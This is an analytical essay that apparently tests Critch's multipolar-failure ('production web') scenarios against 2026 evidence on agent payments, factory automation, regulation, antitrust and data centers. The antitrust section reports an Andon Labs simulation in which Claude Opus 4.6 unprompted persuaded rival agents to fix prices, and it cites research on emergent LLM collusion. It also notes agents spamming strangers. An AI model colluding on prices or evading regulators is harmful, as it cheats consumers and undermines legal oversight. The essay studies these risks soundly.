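OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout in March 2026. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but rarely bought them there. Etsy saw few sales, and Walmart shoppers were about a third as likely to buy inside the chat as when they clicked through to its website. A Walmart executive thought customers were afraid of receiving five boxes if they bought five things separately. Retailers also didn't want to give up their customers, their loyalty programs or the chance to suggest other products.

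Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay, reports far more use of its AI Pay service. It said AI Pay had processed more than 120 million transactions between 5 and 11 February 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *120 Million AI Pay Transactions in a Single Week*. That is about 17 million a day, and x402 took many months to reach the same total. The research company Forrester describes the 120 million as a milestone and doesn't mention a single week, so the figure may be a cumulative total. Even then, the average would be about 4 million a day, because most of the transactions came from Alibaba's AI app Qwen, where AI Pay had only been available since mid-January.

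People mostly used AI Pay to order food and drinks. Alibaba lets users pay at once in the chat (level 2) or set conditions under which the agent pays later (level 3). The 120 million figure doesn't separate the two, but level 2 probably accounts for nearly all of it, since people usually want food and drinks right away.

### Black Friday 2026

Meta released a free AI agent called Muse in September 2026, in time for the Black Friday weekend. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion from all sources during the same days in 2025, so agents' share was about 0.05 percent, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew in 2026.

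Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents at one order in 6,150. The two figures are closer than they look, because agents place larger orders. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), the average order from an agent was $218 this season, compared with $98 for people buying directly. One order in 6,150 would then be worth about

(1 ÷ 6,150) × (218 ÷ 98) ≈ 0.036 percent

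of the money.

Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, and Muse placed just over half of them in the last week of November. The total could still be small if the 2025 count was tiny. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said the technology was three months old and that the people who used it seemed to come back.

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. Orders paid for by an agent are level 2 when the shopper checks the basket before payment and level 3 when the shopper only sets a limit. The holiday figures don't show how common each was.

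Forter also found that 80 percent of agents' orders in late November went through stores' ordinary web pages, up from 15 percent in early September. Muse, for example, clicks through the checkout and fills in the payment form as a person would. Agents that do this don't need a new kind of money or a new standard.

### Services for agents that pay each other

In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents pay one another quickly and in very small amounts, by card or stablecoin. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) gives the example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online store by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. This could happen at level 3, or at level 4 if the sellers were also agents and settled the terms with the merchant's agent.

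More than 30 companies joined as initial partners, but this doesn't show that agents are trading. The card networks' earlier trials were small. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of payments by agents. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, in a controlled test that Mastercard said was not a commercial launch.

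### Version 1d's calendar

Version 1d is the only story with a day count. It opens with CoinMart releasing a digital currency and free software, which resembles the launch of x402. By day 60 there are dozens of trading organizations, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company.

If day 1 is 6 May 2025, day 60 is 4 July and day 150 is 2 October 2025. A generous reader could find matches for both. Coinbase's launch post already listed fifteen organizations building with x402, and OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on day 147.

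The match is very loose, though. The fifteen were mostly ordinary technology companies and projects, whereas the organizations in 1d are programs that look for deals on their own. Instant Checkout didn't use x402, and it started with Etsy rather than almost every major company. CoinMart gives away software that bargains, while x402 only carries out payments. The x402 Foundation, which now manages the standard, didn't start work until day 435, when it had 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that even in the fall of 2026, retailers disagreed about whether to admit shopping agents at all, and Amazon blocked outside agents.

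The choice of day 1 is also arbitrary. Starting the count with Mastercard's Agent Pay in April 2025 or with Muse in September 2026 would give a different result. Counting from x402, 5 December 2026 is day 579. By that day in the story, the organizations are well into their second year and have begun covering the Earth with factories. Critch took no position on the speed, so the mismatch isn't a failed prediction, but the dates don't support 1d either.

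### Verdicts on link 6

The route in 1a has *not appeared*. Companies have been able to give software a stablecoin wallet since at least May 2025, but none of this evidence shows a group of companies leaving banks to trade with each other in digital currency. TRM Labs estimates that agents spent at most about $1.9 million through x402 in sixteen months. Nearly all x402 money is in USDC, whose value depends on Circle's promise to pay out ordinary dollars. In 1a the digital currencies also hide the companies' dealings from auditors, whereas researchers could count x402 payments only because they are recorded on a public ledger. The verdict would change if companies began settling large, regular bills with each other in digital currency instead of through banks.

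The route in 1c has *appeared in part*. Card networks and banks had already automated most of their work, and they have adapted it for agents with tokens and spending limits. Stripe alone recorded about ten times as much in agent payments in four days as TRM Labs' upper estimate for x402 in sixteen months. But agents still make a tiny share of all payments, a person probably approves many of the payments they make, and most of the buyers are people shopping for themselves, not automated companies. The verdict would change to *appeared* if banks or card networks reported that agents made even a few percent of business payments without a person approving each one.

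Link 6 as a whole has *appeared in part*, because either route is enough. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* allows for either one, so the difference between them doesn't count against Critch's claim about the process. So far people still set the limits, and shops and card companies have good commercial reasons to serve agents even if the rest of the story never happens.

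## Production that needs no people or outside suppliers

An automated steelworks would still need ore, electricity and furnace repairs even if software paid all its bills. Link 7 (self-contained production) requires a group of automated firms to supply all of these themselves. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies do this with the help of robots that can build almost anything.

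### The closure of three firms

Suppose a steelmaker, a robot maker and a power company form a group. The table gives made-up figures for each company's yearly spending, in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Purchases from the other two | Purchases from outside firms | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaker | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Robot maker | 12 | 48 | 40 | 100 |
| Power company | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
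| Group | 24 | 111 | 65 | 200 |

Closure is the share of all these inputs that comes from inside the group:

24 ÷ 200 = 12 percent.

Now the three firms hand every decision to software, including setting prices and approving orders. They dismiss the managers, buyers and engineers, who earned $15 million of the wages, and pay an outside AI company $5 million instead. Closure changes only slightly, to 24 ÷ 190, or 12.6 percent, because the ore, motors, spare parts and maintenance crews still come from outside.

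The firms could go further and replace their remaining workers with the group's own robots. That turns $50 million of wages into $50 million of purchases from the robot maker. But the robot maker needs outside parts to build those robots, say $30 million worth. Closure is then

(24 + 50) ÷ (190 + 30) ≈ 34 percent.

So a group with no employees at all could still get two thirds of its inputs from outsiders.

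A group with a high closure figure can also still depend on outsiders for something essential. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines required for the most advanced computer chips. A group with 99 percent closure couldn't expand its chip production if those machines were in the other 1 percent.

Competition also does not automatically make automated firms buy more from each other. A steelmaker that buys expensive robots from another member of the production web is at a disadvantage to one that buys the cheapest robots available anywhere. Critch's mechanism would produce a closed group only if automated firms were the better suppliers of nearly everything. By then, the production web would probably be most of the economy rather than a separate part of it.

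### Factories without workers on the floor

Factories that run unattended existed before Critch's stories. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

In China such plants are known as "dark factories", because machines can work with the lights off. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report by two journalists from China's state news agency, describes a visit at ten in the evening to one owned by a machine tool company in Shenyang. Hardly anyone was in sight. Driverless carts took workpieces to more than ten large machining centers, and robotic arms loaded them into the machines. Previously, a worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A manager said productivity had risen by 50 percent.

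This factory is more relevant to link 7 than most factories because machine tools cut the parts for other machines. But it covers only one stage of production, and outside suppliers have to provide its metal, electronics and electricity.

The same reporters visited an ore-processing plant of the steel company Ansteel, where robots inspect and sweep the floor around two huge grinding mills. The plant still depends on its staff, who now run the whole process from a control center two kilometers away.

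China has more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, over 9,000 "advanced" ones, over 500 "excellent" ones and 15 in the top grade. Those grades reflect how far a factory has modernized, so the totals don't show how many could run without people.

### Five million industrial robots

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, but the total grew by about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced retired ones. China has around 2 million industrial robots, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

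South Korea has the highest robot density, with 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, which is still more than nine people per robot. Germany has 469, or about 21 people per robot, and the world average is 152, or about 66 people per robot. Density is an imperfect measure of progress toward link 7 because it can rise when a factory closes a department as well as when it buys robots.

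Most of these machines also need people to tell them exactly what to do. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or have a person controlling them remotely. Engineers write the scripts and change them for each new product, and technicians repair the robots. Gondauri and Batiashvili therefore treat industrial robots as a lasting capacity for physical work that needs maintenance and energy, rather than as fully autonomous agents.

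### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

A robot that could learn new jobs quickly would need fewer of those engineers. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the overall job.

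How good a 96 percent success rate is depends on what counts as one attempt. If the figure refers to single brackets and a car needs ten, the probability of getting all ten right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent, and someone would have to correct about one set in three. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. Google DeepMind (2026) had acknowledged in July that its robots needed to move faster.

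People also prepared the robot for this particular job. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the model, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. This is encouraging for Mercedes-Benz, since many factory projects take longer. But the trial was a proof of concept for one step in a car plant, and Mercedes-Benz employees and outside suppliers did nearly everything else.

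### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, put several of them in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code they wrote from this practice. They then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

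OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, the task closest to factory work. Every model could easily walk the robot to a destination. Soft and awkward objects were much harder. The models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine.

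A maintenance worker handles soft and awkward objects all day, including hoses, cables and jammed packaging. A simulated robot never wears out, so this test doesn't show whether robots could repair each other. People chose the tasks, built the scenes and decided what counted as success.

Robots are improving quickly, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in three months. Playground sells robot evaluations and has an interest in exciting results, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80 percent success rate would be far too low for a factory with nobody to fix the failures.

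### Purchases among AI companies

The AI industry may look closer to a closed group because its largest companies buy so much from each other and invest in each other. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run it on Nvidia's chips. Two months earlier, Nvidia had said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to install huge numbers of Nvidia's chips.

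Critics call these deals circular because the investor gets some of its money back as sales. Circular financing concerns where customers get their money, so it is different from closure, which concerns where producers get their inputs. A simplified example with made-up figures shows why the difference matters.

An AI developer spends $50 billion a year on computing from a cloud company and $20 billion on staff and other outside costs. The cloud company spends $60 billion on chips from a chipmaker and $40 billion on buildings, electricity and labor. The chipmaker spends $20 billion, all of it on its own staff and on the outside factories that make its chips. The closure of this group is

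(50 + 60) ÷ (70 + 100 + 20) = 110 ÷ 190 ≈ 58 percent.

That is far higher than for the steelmaker and its partners, but much of it is the chipmaker's profit. Chips that cost $20 billion to design and make count as $60 billion of inputs from inside the group. Without its outside suppliers, the group couldn't produce any chips.

Now the chipmaker invests $30 billion in the developer. Closure stays at 58 percent, because an investment isn't an input. If the developer spends the money on more computing from the cloud company, closure rises to 140 ÷ 220, or about 64 percent, although the group is no better at making chips without outsiders. A closure figure for AI companies therefore means little without a list of what they can't make themselves.

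The real companies depend on many people and outside suppliers. Nvidia pays other manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips, and data centers need builders, electricians and power companies. The deals also assume that people and ordinary businesses will eventually pay for AI. If they don't, the developers won't be able to pay for their computing, and their investors will lose money and sales.

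Research labor is the input that the AI industry is most clearly starting to supply itself. When OpenAI's agents run experiments that its staff would otherwise have run, the company supplies some of its own labor. That could raise the industry's closure long before robots can build a data center.

### How fast robots could build robots

Industry might grow very quickly once robots could do all the physical work of making more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that a fully automated industrial base could reproduce itself about once a year. They assumed today's physical technology and a starting point at which production no longer needs people, because AI can do all mental work and robots have replaced human physical labor.

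The current pace is much slower. At 9 percent a year, the number of industrial robots doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.09 ≈ 8 years.

Over ten years, that rate would multiply the number by about 2.4, while doubling every year would multiply it by about 1,000. To double the world's 5 million robots in one year, manufacturers would have to make more than eight times as many as they did in 2025. Even that would be slower than Version 1d, where each factory builds five more a day, so the total could grow sixfold daily.

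The main objection is that the slowest input limits everything else. If each robot needs a certain amount of electricity and the supply doubles every five years, the number of working robots can't double every year for long. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold back growth even if machines do most of the others. A defender of the fast estimate can answer that robots would also build power plants, and faster than people do. That answer is reasonable for construction time but weaker for permits, land and ore deposits.

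Forecasts about robots also have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects many predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put the real market for personal robots ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected one in every household by 2020. These failures are a reason to doubt predicted dates, but they have less bearing on how fast industry would grow once capable robots arrived. The results from late 2026 suggest the wait may be shorter than the failures imply.

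### Verdict on link 7

Link 7 is *not yet testable*. A group of firms can't get all its labor from its own members until machines can do nearly every job, including repairs. So far, link 2 has appeared only in part, mostly in office work, and link 4 has not appeared outside experiments. Dark factories show that one stage of production can run for a while without workers on the floor, and the robot tests show that machines are taking on more varied work. Neither is close to the story's network of mines, builders, utilities and factories.

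Nobody could have built such a network by December 2026, so its absence is little evidence against Critch. The verdict would change to *appeared in part* if automated firms in several of these industries supplied most of each other's inputs, including repairs, without workers. It would change to *not appeared* if machines could do all this work and automated firms still bought much of what they needed from human-run companies.

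## Whether regulators and courts can still follow and stop automated firms

A network of firms that supplied all its own inputs would be hard to stop, because no bank, landlord or power company could cut it off. The AI-run businesses of 2026 depend on all three, so authorities have many ways to reach them. Link 8 (regulators and courts losing track) describes a time when those ways no longer work.

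Critch's stories contain four claims about why regulators and courts might be unable to follow or stop automated firms, and any of them could be true while the others are false. The companies' payments leave no usable trail, countries with loose rules push others to loosen theirs, cheap goods make it almost impossible to show legal harm, and shutting the companies down would eventually do too much damage.

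### Following the money

In Version 1a, auditors learn little once companies stop using "human currencies", as *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* calls them. But the public ledger behind x402 shows the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the time of every payment. It doesn't show who owns either address, or whether a person, a script or an AI agent ordered the payment, so TRM Labs could only estimate the agents' share.

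To identify the wallet's owner, an investigator would trace its money back to the exchange that sold the tokens, then get a court order for the customer's identity, which exchanges in most rich countries have to check. If the customer was a company, its records might show which program made the purchase and on what instructions. The trail can break if the money passed through unidentified wallets, the customer is a shell company, or the company deleted its records.

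The main American law on dollar-backed tokens, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, takes effect by 18 January 2027. It requires issuers to back every token with cash or similarly safe assets and to publish their reserves monthly. They must also check their customers' identities, report suspicious activity and be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it. Circle can already freeze USDC at a particular address, so a firm that keeps its money in USDC is easier to cut off than one that keeps it in banknotes. The identity checks are less complete because they cover only the issuer's own customers, and tokens can change hands many times afterward.

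Some digital currencies, such as Monero, hide the sender, recipient and amount, so the story's version is technically possible. But the agents whose payments researchers have studied use dollar tokens and cards.

Governments can also choose to collect less information. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to a federal registry, because it considered the rule a burden on small businesses. That makes it harder to find out who owns a shell company, whether a person or a program runs it.

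### Competition between countries

In Version 1c, a few countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their success forces stricter countries to do the same. Several governments did loosen or postpone AI rules in 2025 and 2026, often because they feared falling behind.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop American states from impeding AI development. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, explain that it called for a single federal standard and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override conflicting state rules. The order objected to a patchwork of laws and described a race with America's adversaries. People who want AI companies to train on copyrighted work without licenses make a similar argument about competition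 with China.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of an agreement. That November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because technical standards weren't ready and partly to help European companies compete.

These decisions only partly resemble 1c. None of them came after automated companies had left en masse for a country with looser rules, and no country has had an economic boom from hosting such companies. The governments acted on what they expected to happen, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

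Lawmakers also put up a good deal of resistance. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York restricted pricing algorithms that October. California also regulates AI more strictly than most states, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. This counts only slightly against Critch, because California's rules are mild compared with requiring a named person to approve every large deal.

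### What counts as harm in antitrust law

American courts judge most antitrust cases by the consumer welfare standard, looking mainly at how a company's conduct affects prices and output. Economists measure the effect on buyers as a change in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

Suppose customers buy 100 units of a product at $10 each, and sales fall by 10 units for every dollar added to the price. If the sellers conspire to charge $11, sales fall to 90 and customers lose

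(100 + 90) ÷ 2 × $1 = $95.

If automated companies instead cut the price to $4, sales rise to 160 and customers gain

(100 + 160) ÷ 2 × $6 = $780.

A court using this standard would find harm in the conspiracy and a large benefit in the price cut. The calculation leaves out whether anyone still controls the companies.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents, discounts and vacancies, and RealPage used data from their competitors to suggest higher prices. The company also pushed property managers to accept its suggestions automatically. The states that sued say this inflated rents and left renters unable to find a better deal elsewhere.

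Renters began suing RealPage in late 2022, and the federal government followed in 2024. In a settlement announced in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents. The Justice Department says that any private data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old, and that the company must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025).

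Renters did better in the RealPage rent-pricing case, where a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Illinois and other states were still suing, and a court had just refused to dismiss their case.

The federal settlement with RealPage came about three years after the first lawsuits, but lawyers worked out what the software was doing and forced the company to change it. They had people to question and sue, though, because RealPage's executives chose how the software worked and landlords chose to use it. The case is therefore weak evidence about a company run by software.

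### New laws on pricing algorithms

California's new law on pricing algorithms covers every industry. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), it bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. A second law raised the maximum corporate fine for antitrust violations from $1 million to $6 million, or twice what the violator gained or the victim lost, if that is more.

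New York's law applies only to rents, but it goes further. It bans landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of software that collects data from two or more owners, apparently even if the data are public. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked its enforcement against the software, finding the company "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order covers only part of the law, and RealPage has since urged the court to keep the order in place, as Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports.

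So a regulator may fully understand an algorithm and still be unable to ban it. The obstacle is different in Critch's stories, where the companies are too fast and too opaque to regulate.

Other new laws cover companies that charge people different prices based on their personal data. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted the practice, according to the Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). In November 2026 the New York City Council voted to ban it, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. New York State requires a notice whenever an algorithm has used a customer's data to set a price. That rule survived a free speech challenge in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*.

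### Agents that fix prices

AI agents can also fix prices without a company like RealPage to connect them. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and nobody had suggested a cartel.

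Real companies whose agents did this would be in serious legal trouble. Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States even if they do little damage, and the emails would be strong evidence.

Cartels are harder to prosecute when there are no emails between the firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments that tested whether language models reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Earlier pricing programs could do so too, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models have fewer of these drawbacks, which makes it more plausible that real businesses would use them. If two agents watch each other's prices and both learn that a price war is unprofitable, there may be no agreement for a prosecutor to prove. American law generally allows competitors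 to follow each other's prices as long as they decide independently.

It is uncertain how often AI agents would collude in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents based on DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices in competition with each other, with varying access to their competitors' past prices. The paper points out that language models were trained on textbooks about competition and may use that knowledge without being asked. Collusion may break down when the agents differ, as they usually would in a real industry.

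### Why raised prices don't test the story

All these cases and experiments are about prices that are too high or unfairly different, whereas the production web sells goods very cheaply. Even if a prosecutor can prove that software raised rents, that doesn't show that anyone could win a case against software that halved them.

Antitrust law has only a narrow rule against low prices. In the United States, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must show that a company sold below cost and was likely to recover the losses later by raising prices. A company whose robots made everything cheaply could undercut all its rivals and still profit on each sale. The legal scholar Lina Khan argued in 2017 that the consumer welfare standard had already left courts poorly equipped to deal with Amazon for much the same reason.

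Critch is therefore right about this part of the law, but he overstates its importance. A town can sue a factory for poisoning its water, and a worker can sue over an injury, without proving that prices rose. The story ends with companies using up farmland, water and oxygen, which environmental law covers in most countries. Cheap goods wouldn't stop courts from recognizing that harm, though courts might still act too late or lack the power to enforce their rulings.

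### Who is liable for an agent

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its AI is a small claim against Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

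A discussion among law professors, including Daly (2024), quotes the tribunal's reply that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it reflects the principle that a company can't blame its software for what the software tells customers.

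Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its Comet browser, which has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without permission, which would violate a federal hacking law from 1986. A judge agreed in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm.

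At the appeal hearing in June, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the court answered a narrower question, ruling that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the hacking law, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site. It therefore threw out the order against Perplexity and in September let that ruling stand, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

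The court limited its ruling. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant under other laws, and it noted that Amazon can still set terms for its own users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, considers the ruling a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that shoppers could now face the claims that Perplexity escaped, and that a software company that does more for its users might, at some undefined point, become responsible itself.

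One reason the court gave was that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Much as in Critch's story, a benefit to shoppers helped protect an automated service from a shutdown, although Perplexity would probably have won on the wording of the law anyway.

In both cases, the software was acting for someone, the airline in one and the shopper in the other. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from defending themselves by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. American law has also long allowed two programs to make a binding contract even if nobody at either company knows about it, so the companies must honor deals that no one supervised.

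Knowing whom to sue may not be enough to stop an automated firm. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. A fine changes a board's behavior because its members understand what they did wrong and want to keep their money, but software might pay the fine out of that year's profits and keep doing what it was fined for.

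### Companies with nobody in charge

A corporation in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, must have at least one director, and every director must be human. British companies also need at least one human director.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way around such rules in the United States, using a limited liability company, a more flexible type of business. Someone sets up the company as its only member, writes an agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. The program would then control a company that can own property and sign contracts. But in many states, including Delaware, such a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Whether an agreement could be written to prevent that is disputed.

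Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed companies to be managed by programs on a blockchain, but only if the programs can be updated. This requirement at least leaves a way to change what such a company does.

These rules offer less protection from the production web than they seem to. The companies in Version 1a still have boards, whose members are worried and overwhelmed. A human director who approves whatever the software recommends satisfies the law in Delaware and London, and would in the story too, so the law can make somebody responsible for a company without ensuring that they understand its business.

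### The cost of stopping a firm

Stopping an automated business is easy while somebody controls its computers and bank account. Bottleneck Labs switched off two of its agents when they were spamming strangers. Speed can make stopping a program harder. In 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes before the staff could stop it. Exchanges handle this by pausing trading automatically when prices move too far, which shows that regulators can build a stop into a market that trades faster than people can react.

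Critch's claim is about dependence, though. The civil war in Version 1c would be partly against people who depend on the companies for survival, whereas nobody depends on a candle shop in San Francisco to that extent.

TikTok is a mild comparison, although people run it. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app was unavailable for less than a day. President Trump then delayed enforcement for a year, until a new joint venture took over the American business. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, but nobody needed it to live. If an app's popularity can delay its lawful shutdown for a year, closing companies that supplied most of a country's food or power would be far harder.

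### Verdicts on link 8

Payments that leave no usable trail have *not appeared*. Agents mostly pay with cards and dollar tokens, and investigators can usually start from a record of the payment, even if they have trouble finding out who ordered it. This verdict would change if authorities repeatedly failed to find the owners behind an automated firm's payments.

Competition between countries has *appeared in part*. The United States and the European Union both moved to loosen or delay rules, partly for fear of falling behind. It would count as *appeared* if enough automated firms moved to countries with looser rules to show up in investment statistics, and stricter countries then relaxed their rules to win them back.

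The claim about legal harm is *not yet testable* because it depends on link 4. No court has had to weigh the low prices of a company without human decision-makers against the loss of human control. The RealPage case shows that the law can deal with software that raises prices, but it doesn't answer Critch's claim, which concerns low prices.

The claim about shutdowns is *not yet testable* either. Testing it would require automated firms that people can't live without, so links 4 and 7 would both have to happen first.

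Link 8 as a whole is also *not yet testable*. Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with software that people own and direct, and they have usually found someone to hold responsible.

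## Whether data centers and their power supply take resources from people

Critch's stories end with link 10 (loss of resources people need), as farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle. Nothing like this has happened, but people already argue at county meetings about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. These buildings need electricity, water, land, chips and a great deal of money.

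Critics of data centers usually claim something weaker than link 10. They may say that data centers use things other people could have used, which is true of any industry. They may also say that data centers raise prices for other people, which is more serious because those people never chose to deal with the industry, or that data centers leave people short of something they need to live. The evidence for these three claims varies a lot by resource.

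### Electricity worldwide and in PJM

The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It forecast that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 percent. Aluminum smelters already use slightly more than that, about 980 TWh a year, since the world makes about 70 million tonnes of new aluminum annually and each tonne takes around 14 megawatt-hours.

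The demand is very unevenly spread, though. The agency expected data centers to account for about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. Much of the US demand is in the territory of PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, gives a forecast that PJM's peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. The regulator considers data centers the main reason PJM might run short of power.

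### How a new customer changes everyone's bill

A large new customer can affect household bills through generation, capacity and the grid.

Generation is the electricity itself. A grid operator normally runs the cheapest power plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. When a data center adds demand, the operator may have to run a more expensive plant, and everyone then pays that plant's price.

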